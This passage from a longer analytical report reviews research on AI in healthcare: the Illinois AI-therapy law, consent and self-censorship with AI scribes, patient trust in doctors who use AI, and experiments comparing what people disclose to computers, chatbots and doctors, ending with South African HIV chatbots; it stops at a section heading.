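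The main objection to the Illinois law is that many people would never see a therapist because of cost, shame or a long wait, and the law could take away the only place where they would talk about their problems. For them, as for people in villages with no clinician, the fair comparison is between AI and no help at all.

The Act doesn't completely remove that outlet, because it restricts therapy providers and doesn't punish people for confiding in a chatbot. It also exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, so people can probably still discuss their problems with general chatbots such as ChatGPT. This weakens the objection, but also the protection, because someone who loses access to a therapy app may tell the same secrets to a chatbot not designed for therapy.

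Illinois's law is hardest to defend where it stops therapists from offering something safer than a general chatbot. A psychologist there can't give clients a chatbot for therapeutic conversations between sessions, even if she reads every transcript and steps in when someone is in danger. Her clients can still use a general chatbot on their own, and she may never learn what they told it. Illinois could allow the supervised version under a waiver like Utah's, with a therapist reviewing every conversation at first, while still banning companies from selling therapy with no clinician involved.

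## What happens to patients' trust and openness when their doctor uses AI

An AI scribe, also known as ambient documentation, records the consultation and drafts the medical note. It assists the clinician, who corrects the note and makes the medical decisions. Unlike AI Consult in Kenya, which receives only what the clinician types, a scribe records everything the patient says. In Illinois, a therapist needs a client's written consent before using AI to record or transcribe a session. In most clinics elsewhere, the doctor asks for consent aloud at the start of the visit.

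The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that over 80% of the US physicians who responded use AI at work, mostly for notes and summaries. Their greatest concerns were patients' privacy and the patient-doctor relationship. Both concerns have some basis. Most patients accept being recorded for these notes, but many expect to say less about sensitive subjects during the recording. In experiments, people also trust an unfamiliar doctor slightly less when they learn the doctor uses AI.

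### What the software records and where it goes

*Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) studied an early trial of AI scribes at NYU Langone Health in New York. The researchers watched and interviewed 18 clinicians and surveyed 103 patients who had experienced the technology.

The clinician records the visit, sometimes on a phone, while talking to the patient as usual. The software turns the speech into text, and a language model drafts a note for the clinician to correct and add to the medical record. The recording includes remarks that a doctor writing a note by hand could leave out, such as a patient's mention of an affair.

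The company that makes the software may also keep the conversation. One NYU doctor recalled the product team saying it would store the data for up to a year and study the transcripts to improve the software. Many of the other clinicians weren't sure how the company stored or protected the data, so they would have struggled to explain it to patients.

Of the patients, 74.8% were comfortable with their doctor using the software, but 59.2% did not want the company to have their data, so at least a third held both views. Some may not have realised that the company could already have a recording of their visit.

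These patients were a fairly select group. Their average age was 37, more than 80% had finished college, and each received $30 for an hour-long survey. Anyone who had refused to let a doctor record them was probably missing from the sample.

### What patients expect to leave out

For a routine physical examination, 63.1% of the patients said that the recording would not change their behaviour. On other subjects, many said that they would be more likely to censor themselves:

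| Subject of the conversation | Patients who expected to censor themselves |
|---|---|
| Mental health | 35.0% |
| Sexual health | 40.8% |
| Illicit activity | 51.5% |

Among the patients asked, 77.7% wanted to know whether talking about illegal activity in a recorded visit carried legal risks. One patient, worried about the political climate around women's health, said they would be "terrified that this information could be gathered and used against me."

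Levy and colleagues found a similar pattern when they surveyed patients about what they hide. Fear of consequences and of the medical record was more common for serious subjects. A doctor's kindness can reduce a patient's fear of judgement, but it doesn't affect who can obtain a recording.

The percentages in the table are predictions, and Lawrence and colleagues did not measure what anyone withheld. They may be too high, because people can forget about a recorder once they start talking. Some patients would also have kept quiet without one. But the predictions could be too low if people who feel relaxed about the idea of being recorded become nervous in the room. Self-censorship can also range from choosing a vaguer word to hiding a drug habit, and these have very different medical consequences.

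Patients at an English fracture clinic were less worried. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* (Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller, 2026) reports that 16 of 54 expected to be less open about their concerns, while 24 disagreed. This may be because people with a broken wrist have less to hide than people with depression. The patients were also predicting how they would behave, since they answered in the waiting room, and only six said they understood the technology very well.

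A much larger survey asked patients after visits that a scribe had recorded. In Shah, Murtagh and colleagues' *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes* (2026), 70.1% of 2,202 Stanford patients found the scribe helpful and 73.6% wanted their clinician to use it again. This is good evidence that many patients like scribes, but little evidence about how open they are with their doctors. The survey didn't ask about privacy or trust, and a patient who lied about drinking might still have found the scribe helpful. About 60% of respondents were 70 or older, and the survey left out patients who had declined the recording.

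Researchers could measure withholding directly by switching on an AI scribe for a randomly chosen half of visits, then asking every patient anonymously whether they had left anything out. Counting sensitive subjects in the notes would be less reliable, because a scribe may write down things a busy doctor would have skipped.

Such a trial might even find that patients say more with a scribe. A doctor who isn't typing can look at the patient, and one NYU doctor described stepping back from the monitor to face patients. As an invented example, suppose that 40 of 100 patients with a sexual problem would mention it in an ordinary visit, but 8 of those 40 would keep quiet if they were recorded. To make up for that loss, 8 of the other 60, or about 13%, would have to speak up because of the doctor's extra attention. A gain of that size isn't absurd.

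### Fuller explanations reduce consent

Lawrence and colleagues also tested how much the explanation matters. Of 103 patients, 81.6% consented when they received only basic information about the software. When the same patients also learned about its AI features, data storage and the companies involved, 55.3% consented. At least 27 people, about a third of those who had consented with the basic information, refused once they knew more.

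A clinic that wants as many patients as possible to agree has a reason to keep the explanation short. But some of the patients who agree would refuse if they knew more. If they learn the rest later, perhaps from news of a data breach, they may feel as deceived as the patient who discovered that "Jennifer" at her clinic was a chatbot.

Patients might not put most of the blame for a breach on the doctor. Among the NYU patients, 76.7% said the software company should be responsible and 5.8% said physicians should, although 64.1% held physicians accountable for medical errors linked to the software. But a patient who doesn't blame the doctor for a breach may still say less at the next visit.

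Refusals are much rarer in practice than the longer explanation would suggest. Lawrence and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 2.5 million uses at Kaiser Permanente in California, where fewer than 0.5% of patients refused after seeing a sign or hearing an explanation. Social pressure probably explains some of the difference. One NYU doctor asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" Patients were also deciding about real visits rather than hypothetical ones, which must account for some of it too.

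The Stanford results also suggest that refusal rates understate reluctance, so a low rate doesn't prove that a clinic's patients are comfortable. In the survey, 18.9% did not want the scribe at a future visit, although all of them had just had a visit with one.

Hiding the details can also reduce trust immediately if patients notice that something is missing. epocrates' *Patient trust in AI-supported care depends on context, clinician control* (2026) summarises workshops in which 34 Australians rated imaginary cases from 0 to 7. For long-term care, average trust fell from 5.1 to 4.4 when it was less clear how AI and patients' data would be used and which organisations were involved. In urgent care, similar uncertainty did not reduce the benefit participants expected from AI, because they cared more about fast treatment. The sample was tiny, but the result is consistent with the one from New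 York, where the short explanation may have kept patients from thinking of the difficult questions.

In a Pew Research Center survey, 72% of US adults said it was extremely or very important that a provider tells them about using AI, and 53% thought they had little or no say in the matter (Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*).

Lawrence and colleagues recommend asking patients for permission to record twice, first with details before the visit and then again in the room. This gives patients time to think and makes it easier to refuse. They also suggest letting patients accept recording for routine visits but not for mental health assessments. That would help people who know in advance what they will discuss, but sensitive subjects can come up unexpectedly, as they did with two patients in the Boston study of AMIE. Patients would be better protected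 if they could pause the recording at any moment and have passages deleted afterwards.

Clinics can also change what they have to disclose. The longer explanation covered several things at once, so the study can't show which of them put people off. But patients in the English clinic most often said that assurance about data protection would make them more comfortable. A hospital could delete the audio once the doctor has signed the note and forbid the software company to use it for anything else. A full explanation would then give patients less to worry about, although the company would lose data it wants for improving its product.

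### Trust in an unfamiliar doctor who uses AI

Using AI may also change what patients think of the doctor. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, randomly assigned 1,276 US adults to see one of four versions of an advertisement for a fictitious family doctor. One version didn't mention AI, and in the other three, the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. The table gives the average ratings on a five-point scale.

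| Advertisement | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| AI for administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| AI for diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| AI for treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

Every mention of AI lowered every rating by a statistically significant amount. The type of use made no significant difference, so even AI that only does paperwork may reduce trust in a doctor.

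The effects are small, however. The largest was a gap of 0.41 standard deviations in willingness to book between people who saw the advertisement with no AI and people who saw the one with AI for treatment. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the first group would be more willing to book than a random person from the second about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

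The experiment also differs from a normal visit in ways that could exaggerate the effect. Doctors don't usually advertise their note-taking software, and readers may wonder why this one does. The comparison advertisement didn't mention AI, so people who saw it may have assumed the doctor used it anyway.

In an earlier experiment, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), 2,280 people read identical medical advice with different labels. They rated it as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when the label named AI or a human together with AI than when it named only a human. Because the advice was identical, the label must have caused the difference, not a doctor's personality.

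Patients who know their doctor seem less bothered when that doctor uses AI. In the focus groups in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, participants generally said their opinion of their provider would not change if the provider used AI. Many took it as a sign that the doctor was keeping up to date. *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery*, a survey at one clinic, found that patients had slightly more confidence in doctors alone than in doctors using a language model, but the difference was not significant.

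Focus groups are weaker evidence than experiments, because people may not want to sound disloyal to their doctor. The two sets of results are still compatible, because someone choosing a doctor from an advertisement knows little else about the doctor, while a patient of ten years knows much more. If AI does reduce trust, it probably affects new patients most, and they haven't yet told the doctor much.

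### Who judges first, and what happens when they disagree

How a doctor uses AI also affects trust. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked members of the German public to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. In the first of two experiments, with 489 people, average trust in the doctor's decisions was 5.37 out of 7 when AI only highlighted features in the eye images and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. People's willingness to follow the doctor's advice did not differ significantly.

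The second experiment, with 570 people, varied when the doctor saw the AI's output. AI that suggested a diagnosis reduced trust when the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, but not when the doctor examined the images independently first. In their comments, participants worried that a mistaken AI would sway the doctor.

That worry is well founded. In a trial in Pakistan, doctors scored lower when the AI's advice contained deliberate errors. Having the doctor judge first may therefore protect both accuracy and trust. Clinicians who worked this way in Everett's trial scored nearly as well as the AI alone. The drawback is time, because the doctor still has to do all the work.

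Schaffernak and colleagues did not say in their scenarios whether the doctor and the AI agreed. *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty* (Shannon, 2026) reports a study of open disagreement from autumn 2026. Participants had a stress-management session with a doctor simulated by a language model, and the doctor came across as lazier and less certain when an AI disagreed with it. The result is a warning for clinics that plan to show patients an AI's opinion beside the doctor's. But because the doctor was simulated, it is weak evidence about how patients would react if an AI disagreed with a doctor they know.

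### What surveys show about human oversight

Surveys about AI in medicine can seem to contradict each other because they ask about different arrangements. In a Gallup survey of US patients and clinicians published in November 2026, over half of adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if a clinician could review and override them (Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*). In a Pew survey published in late October 2026, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for diagnosis and treatment (*Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds*, 2026). The same person could easily give both answers, since "relied on" suggests that the doctor no longer exercises their own judgment.

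People can also be comfortable with an arrangement without preferring it. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* asked 524 US adults whom they would trust most to diagnose a complex case. Most (62.8%) chose a doctor working alone, and 26.7% chose a doctor who consulted AI for a second opinion. Only 7.8% chose AI with a doctor checking its work, although over half accepted this arrangement in Gallup's survey.

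It is unclear whether people are becoming more accepting of AI in their care. Vaidya writes that patients are getting more comfortable with AI decisions. But Lindell's *Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare* reports an Ohio State University poll in which the share open to AI in their care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026.

Gallup also asked clinicians what they thought patients wanted. The survey covered more than 5,000 adults and more than 1,000 primary care clinicians, according to the Taiwanese news report *蓋洛普最新民調* (葉, 2026). *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 36% of clinicians believed their patients were comfortable with AI-driven decisions, about 20 percentage points below the share of patients who said they were.

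Clinicians may be too pessimistic, but the gap could come partly from how the questions were worded. In these reports, the patients' figure applies only if a clinician can override the AI, while the clinicians' figure doesn't have that condition. If Gallup's questions differed in that way, many clinicians may have been right about AI without oversight.

葉 also reports that nearly half of the adults said a clinician's involvement would make them much more comfortable, and that this mattered more to them than privacy or cost. If doctors' checks began to add more errors than they removed, clinics would have to choose between keeping a check that patients trust and dropping it to get better results.

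### Patients who consult AI themselves

Patients now often ask a chatbot about their symptoms before they see a doctor, and they could trust the doctor less if the two disagree. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ding and Wang, 2026) found little sign of this in China. Ding and Wang interviewed 48 people who had used AI for health advice, then surveyed 546 others who had both used it to interpret symptoms and seen a clinician in the previous six months.

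People who rated the AI's explanations one point higher also trusted doctors about half a point more, on five-point scales. Ding and Wang linked almost half of that association to patients' experiences of the AI agreeing with the doctor or helping them understand the doctor's reasoning. Doctors in China often have only a few minutes per patient, so a chatbot's explanation afterwards could plausibly make a prescription look less arbitrary.

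The study can show only an association. Everyone answered all the questions at the same time, so trust in doctors could have shaped people's views of AI instead of the other way round. Some people may also be more trusting, or more inclined to give high ratings in surveys, which would fit with all six of the main measures rising and falling together. The analysis did not adjust for age, education or health.

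The study also can't show that AI users trust doctors more than other people do, because everyone in it used AI. To test that, researchers would have to assign some patients to consult a chatbot before their appointment and others not to. The PreA trial in China came close to this, but its chatbot also sent the doctor a report.

One of the interviews shows how trust can fall. An AI suggested that a woman's radiating pain might be shingles, but her doctor, seeing no rash, recommended a breast examination. After a second doctor confirmed that shingles could cause such pain, she trusted the first doctor less, though she still looked for a doctor's confirmation.

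Many of the people interviewed had hidden their AI use from their doctor. They presented the AI's ideas as their own questions, and one feared the doctor would feel distrusted and treat the patient differently. Those who told their doctor generally described helpful reactions, such as fuller explanations. But patients who expected a bad reaction probably kept quiet, so these accounts may make doctors look more welcoming than they are.

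Doctors' answers suggest that the fear is partly justified. In the American Medical Association survey, most physicians accepted that patients use AI for general health questions, but nearly half would never want them to use it to interpret radiology or pathology results. A patient who has done that has a reason to hide it, and if they do, the doctor can't correct the AI's mistakes. Doctors could make it easier for patients to tell them by asking everyone, as routinely as they ask about medicines, whether they have looked up their symptoms with AI.

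## The Würzburg experiment: what people tell an AI and what they tell a doctor

In an experiment led by the University of Würzburg in Germany, people described their symptoms less fully when they believed a chatbot, rather than a doctor, would read the description. This seems to contradict an older finding that people often admit more about sex and drugs to a computer than to an interviewer.

The two results are compatible because the Würzburg experiment measured how well people described ordinary symptoms, while the older studies tested whether people would admit to something embarrassing. A plausible explanation is that people admit more when they don't fear judgement, and give more detail when they expect to be understood.

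### Computer interviews about sex and drugs

Researchers who study HIV need to know who has unprotected sex or injects drugs, and people often hide both. By the 1990s, some were using audio computer-assisted self-interviews, in which respondents listen to recorded questions, often through headphones, and answer by pressing a key or touching the screen. No interviewer hears the answers, and people who read poorly can still take part.

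In a 1995 survey of adolescent males in the United States, Turner, Ku and colleagues randomly assigned 1,690 respondents to this method or to a paper questionnaire. Reports of sex between males, of injecting drugs and of sexual contact with people who inject drugs were at least three times as common on the computer. Respondents also filled in the paper form themselves, so the lack of an interviewer can't explain the difference. Perhaps they worried that someone would read the form.

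Most of the early studies came from rich countries. *Comparison of the ACASI Mode to Other Survey Modes* (Phoo, Lobo and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 20 studies from Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, most of which compared the computer with a face-to-face interview. The table shows in how many comparisons people reported a behaviour more often to the computer, and in how many they reported it more often to the interviewer.

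| Behaviour | More to the computer | More to the interviewer | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced sex | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Several sexual partners | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Sex for money or goods | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Condom use | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Ever having had a partner | 5 | 6 | 1 |

The computer's advantage is clearest for reports of forced sex, probably the hardest of these to tell a stranger about, and it disappears for reports of having had a partner. Some differences were small enough to be due to chance, but others were large. In a South African study of women, for example, the odds of reporting more than one partner were 6.4 times as high with the computer.

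However, people who admit to more aren't always being more honest. In *Is Audio Computer-Assisted Self-Interview (ACASI) Useful in Risk Behaviour Assessment*, 398 people at a clinic near Mombasa, Kenya, answered the same questions on a computer and with an interviewer. Among the men, 10.8% told the computer that they had injected drugs, but 2.3% told the interviewer. People reported sex work, anal sex and sex between men less often to the computer than to the interviewer. Researchers had recruited them for an HIV trial because of those behaviours, so some may have exaggerated to the interviewer to get a place and the health care that came with it.

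In the Mombasa study, nearly half of the women (49.3%) told the computer that they had paid for sex, compared with 5.8% in the interview. Many were probably sex workers who misunderstood a question about who had paid, and an interviewer would have noticed the mistake.

Three of the studies that Phoo and colleagues reviewed checked people's answers against biological tests. One test, for example, looked for traces of semen in women who said they had not had unprotected sex in the past two days. Of the five comparisons, three found no difference in accuracy, one found that people answered the computer more accurately, and one found that they answered the interviewer more accurately. No biological test can confirm a report of forced sex, so the computer may still get more honest answers on that topic, where its advantage is greatest.

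The benefit also seems to depend more on privacy than on the machine. *An Evaluation of Computer-Assisted Self-Interviews in a School Setting* describes a 1996 study of 368 adolescents in St Paul, Minnesota, who admitted to more on paper than on a computer. Those who sat at computers very close to other students admitted to the least. *Evaluating audio computer assisted self-interviews in urban south African communities*, by contrast, describes a study in Cape Town that put the computer in a private mobile office, where 96.3% of 878 people felt they had privacy.

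### A virtual interviewer that people thought was a puppet

These older programs read out a fixed list of questions. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tested something closer to a chatbot in *It's Only a Computer* (2014). Their virtual interviewer was an animated woman on a screen who nodded, smiled and asked aloud about sleep, mood and other signs of mental illness. She could also express sympathy and ask people to say more.

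The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer. They told the others that a person controlled her and that a colleague in the next room could see and hear them. The researchers chose separately whether a person or a program really controlled her, so what they told participants was often untrue. This design isolates the effect of believing that a human is listening.

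People who thought they were talking to a computer reported less fear of being judged than those who thought a person controlled the interviewer, with average scores of 16.54 and 18.61. They also tried less hard to make a good impression. Who actually controlled the interviewer made no difference to either result. One participant who believed a person was in control said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

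The paper gives the difference in fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but its averages and margins of error imply about 0.4, a modest effect. The researchers also excluded at least 64 of the 239 people they recruited because they gave the wrong answer when asked who had controlled the interviewer. Such exclusions can make randomly assigned groups less alike.

This version of the study measured fear, not what people revealed. Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* reports that in the team's journal article, people also disclosed information more openly when they thought only a computer was listening. But the human in this comparison was a stranger listening in from another room, who had no part in treating them. Patients may feel differently about a doctor who can help them.

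### Describing a headache to a chatbot or a doctor

The Würzburg experiment used a doctor as the human reader. Reis et al. published it in *Nature Health* in 2026 as *Reduced Symptom Reporting Quality During Human-Chatbot Versus Human-Physician Interactions*. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards. Three of the researchers had earlier found that people rated identical medical advice as less reliable when its label mentioned AI. This time they studied what people say before getting advice.

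The 500 participants wrote reports about unusual headaches and flu-like symptoms as if they were patients. The researchers randomly assigned them to believe that either an AI chatbot or a human physician would read their reports. The researchers then used a language model to score how suitable each report was for triage, using a method that physicians had validated.

Reports for the supposed chatbot scored lower and were shorter, averaging 228.7 characters compared with 255.6 for the doctor, according to the University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026). The effect also appeared among participants who really had the symptoms at the time.

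A difference of 27 characters is about a tenth of the report. The missing text could be just a greeting and a thank-you, which people are more likely to write to a doctor, or a detail of about the same length, such as "it came on within a minute", which can mean that a headache is an emergency. The average doesn't show which kind of text people left out. The triage scores are better evidence, because missing pleasantries wouldn't explain why they were lower. However, the scores come from a language model, which may rate longer answers higher for their length alone.

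The researchers' main explanation is uniqueness neglect. People assume that an AI will match them to a standard pattern and miss what is particular about their case, so they see little point in describing it. The researchers also mention doubts about AI's diagnostic ability and worries about privacy. The experiment changed only who people thought would read the report, so it shows that this belief caused the difference but not why. Habit could also play a part, since many people are used to typing a few words into a search box.

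The experiment's main limit as evidence on disclosure is that headaches and flu aren't shameful. Nobody had to decide whether to mention an abortion or a drug habit, so fear of judgement had little chance to affect what people said. Most participants also imagined their symptoms and had nothing to lose by leaving something out.

The experiment also covered only the written report. The researchers warn that poorer reports could lead an AI to give wrong advice, but a chatbot can ask for missing details, as Google's AMIE did in Boston. The result is therefore most worrying for services that sort patients by a single message. The University of Würzburg recommends programming chatbots to ask for missing details and showing people an example of a good description.

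### Experiments on sensitive subjects

A Dutch experiment varied how sensitive the health condition was. In *LLMs for health* (Beets, Jansen and colleagues, 2026), 1,388 adults from a panel representative of the Dutch population imagined using a chatbot in two situations. The experiment had a two-by-two design in which each person read about one less sensitive and one more sensitive condition, either both physical or both psychological. For example, anaemia was a less sensitive physical condition, and an eating disorder was a more sensitive psychological one.

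People were slightly less inclined to use a chatbot for the sensitive conditions, averaging 2.75 on a five-point scale compared with 2.83 for the others. The difference is statistically significant but equivalent to only one person in 12 answering one point lower. Willingness to share personal information with the chatbot did not differ significantly between the conditions and was fairly low overall, at 2.61.

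People's views of chatbots mattered much more than the subject. People who rated the benefits one standard deviation higher were about 0.46 standard deviations more willing to disclose, while those who rated the risks one standard deviation higher were 0.18 standard deviations less willing. These are associations, so people who already tell chatbots a lot may have come to see more benefits in them. But the results suggest that people who find a chatbot useful may accept a fair amount of risk to their privacy.

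The Dutch result is weak evidence against the idea that people confide in machines. In every scenario, the person had already seen a doctor or psychologist and wanted the chatbot to answer remaining questions or summarise a letter. Someone who has told a psychologist about an eating disorder has already made the hardest disclosure. The experiment also had no human listener for comparison, so people could have been just as reluctant to tell another person.

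Stigma seems to matter more when a study asks people to choose between an AI and a health professional. In research from the University of Westminster and University College London, described in IET's *Patients more likely to discuss some health conditions with AI*, people preferred a health professional for severe conditions such as cancer, but less so for conditions that carry a stigma.

Of the 2026 studies, *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* by Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues appears to contradict the confession idea most directly. They asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" The conversation was the same for everyone, but it took place with a doctor in person, a doctor by text or a chatbot.

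| Listener | Willingness to disclose | Agreement that they had chatted with a machine (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor in person | 4.78 | 3.10 |
| Doctor by text | 4.23 | 5.12 |
| Chatbot | 3.85 | 5.92 |

People were least willing to disclose information to the chatbot, significantly less than to a doctor in person but not significantly less than to a doctor by text. Comparing the chatbot with the doctor by text should isolate the effect of AI, because both conversations appeared as text on a phone. But this test largely failed, because people in the doctor-by-text group tended to think they had been talking to a machine.

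The study therefore shows that people asked to imagine discussing hearing voices would rather do so in person than by text. It is much weaker evidence on whether they would rather tell a human than an AI. Hearing voices is also an unusual thing to ask about, because a person who admits to it may fear being sent to hospital, and talking to a machine that doesn't judge them would not remove that fear. However, people said they felt about equally free of judgement and pressure in all three conversations, which is evidence against the idea that a chatbot puts people at ease.

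### How information went missing in Oxford

Unlike these experiments, a randomised study from Oxford followed conversations through to a decision. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of illnesses and asked them to act as the patient. Participants had to decide what care they needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some had one of three language models to help. The others could use anything they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

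The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the whole description. People who used the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. They were no better than the control group at choosing the right care, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

The transcripts show where the information was lost. The table gives the share of cases in which each model named a relevant condition.

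| Model | With the whole description | In conversation with a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points between the description and the chat, and by at least another 34 between the chat and the person's final answer. So the larger drop came after the AI had mentioned a correct condition. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, of which only a third were correct, and people were not very good at telling which to believe.

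Incomplete messages help explain what was lost between the description and the chat. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the person added symptoms later, sometimes in reply to the model's questions, but in the other nine they never did. One person with the symptoms of gallstones, for example, left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came.

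Two people described the same dangerous bleed around the brain to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o's advice to that person was to seek emergency care, and its advice to the other was to lie down in a dark room. A good doctor would have asked how the headache began. The symptoms both people mentioned were already alarming, so the bad advice was in large part the model's failure.

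These people were playing a role, with every symptom written down in front of them, so they weren't hiding anything out of shame. They probably didn't know which symptoms mattered. One person did withhold information on purpose, but only to test whether the model's suggestions were right. The study had no group who talked to a doctor, so it can't show that people would have told a human more. It does show how badly an AI can do when the patient decides what is relevant.

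The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models are old. Current models know more medicine and may be better at asking for missing information. Better questions would help when people leave out details, but people still might not choose the right suggestion. Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room* reports that ChatGPT Health, a newer product, recommended slower care than experts advised in 51.6% of emergency scenarios.

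Testing newer models on simulated patients wouldn't settle the question either. When Bean and colleagues replaced the human participants with a language model acting as the patient, 60.7% of the answers included a relevant condition, far more than with real people. This is a good reason to be careful with Microsoft's diagnostic results, which also come from a simulated patient. Studies with real people are still uncommon. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found 14 studies of chatbots meant to support communication with patients, and 11 of them evaluated only the AI's text.

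### Detail and candour

Disclosure has at least two parts. Candour is whether someone admits to an embarrassing or risky fact, and detail is how fully they describe what they do mention. A man may freely tell a chatbot that he is impotent but not say when it began or which medicines he takes. He may also describe his headaches precisely to his doctor but never mention the impotence.

The older computer interviews measured candour, mostly through questions that needed only a yes, a no or a number, so it hardly mattered whether the machine understood the person. The Würzburg experiment measured how much detail people gave when they described, in their own words, something that few would hide. Both results are what we should expect if fear of judgement limits candour and doubts about being understood limit detail.

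An invented example shows what this means for care. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients with a sexual problem would tell a doctor about it, and that 80% of those would give enough detail for good advice. The doctor could then help 32 patients. If 60 would tell a chatbot, but only 70% of those would give enough detail, the chatbot could help 42. All 100 would mention a headache to either, so at the same rates of detail the doctor could help 80 and the chatbot 70.

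Fear of consequences can also limit candour, alongside fear of judgement. People in the older surveys answered researchers who promised confidentiality, and Gratch and colleagues quote an earlier review that describes the impression that answers "'disappear' into the computer". A chatbot today may keep the conversation under the user's name, which could bring back the fear that led many patients in New York to expect to censor themselves when an AI scribe recorded their visit. *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, a survey on sexual health chatbots, found that people were more comfortable giving a chatbot sensitive health information than information that could identify them. People may therefore tell an anonymous chatbot more than they would tell one that requires a login.

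When a chatbot prepares a report for a doctor, as PreA and AMIE do, patients could be as guarded as they are with a doctor and also give the short answers they give a machine. Good follow-up questions would draw out more detail but wouldn't make patients less guarded.

### An experiment that could decide

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to measure candour and detail in the same patients. They could do this at a sexual health clinic, where patients have real symptoms and secrets. Before the appointment, every patient would answer questions on the same software. The researchers would tell half of them that only an AI would read their answers, and the other half that a doctor would. Within each half, the software would ask some patients fixed questions. For the others, it would repeat back what they had said and ask about it, to show that it had understood.

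To measure candour, the researchers would ask patients about recent drug use and compare their answers with a urine test they had agreed to. To measure detail, they would ask about an ordinary symptom, such as pain, and count the useful facts each patient gave before being asked for them in a follow-up question. Each explanation predicts a different result.

| What holds people back | Drug use admitted to the AI, compared with the doctor | Detail given to the AI, compared with the doctor |
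|---|---|---|
| Fear of judgement | More | About the same |
| Doubt about being understood | About the same | Less, unless the software shows that it understands |
| Fear of where the record goes | Less, if people trust the doctor more with it | About the same |

More than one of these explanations could be true. If patients admitted more drug use to the AI but described their pain less well, that would support the first two. If they admitted the same amount to the AI and the doctor, fear of judgement and fear of the record might be cancelling each other out, so the researchers would also need to ask patients what had worried them.

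The experiment would have to be large, because it can only detect hidden drug use in patients whose urine tests positive. Suppose 30% of these patients would admit their drug use to a doctor and 40% to an AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the experiment would need about 350 patients with positive tests in each group. If one patient in five tested positive, the clinic would need to enrol about 3,500 people. South Africa would be a good place to try it, since people there already talk to the chatbots Aimee and Self-Cav about sex, HIV and violence.

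## Aimee and Self-Cav in South Africa: talking about sex, HIV and violence

Aimee is a WhatsApp chatbot for South African women aged 16 to 24. The non-profit Audere developed it with Shout-It-Now, a health service for young people, and has since merged it into Self-Cav, a similar chatbot that Audere runs with the national health department.

Young women have told Aimee about abuse and thoughts of suicide, and about half of those who talked with the AI later got a test, medicine or other care. This fits the claim that AI helps people in poorer settings raise taboo subjects and then seek care. But the study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of these women would have sought care without Aimee.

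### Why young women avoid clinics

Women aged 15 to 24 make up about 8% of South Africa's population but about 40% of its new HIV infections, according to allAfrica's *Meet the AI Chatbot That's Talking to Young South Africans*. Most government clinics stock free daily PrEP (pre-exposure prophylaxis) pills, which can cut the risk of HIV infection almost to zero. In 2026 South Africa also introduced lenacapavir, a PrEP injection that lasts six months. The country soon accounted for more than half of all Africans using the injection, according to allAfrica's *Bhekisisa Analysed South Africa's First LEN Roll-Out Data* (2026).

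Young women may not come for PrEP even when it is free. Unathi Mazibuko (not her real name), a 24-year-old graduate from Cape Town, told allAfrica that asking nurses about sex gets you "judgement and weird looks". PrEP also carries a stigma because it contains the same type of drugs as HIV treatment. Some young women fear that people will think they have HIV or sleep around, and many don't believe they are at risk.

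There are practical obstacles too. *Self-Care from Anywhere* (Bokolo, Govathson and colleagues, 2026) lists long journeys, short opening hours and overworked staff. A chatbot can spare a woman the nurse's disapproval and save her a trip when she only has a question. But she still has to get the medicine from someone, and her boyfriend may still find the pills.

### From the first question to the clinic

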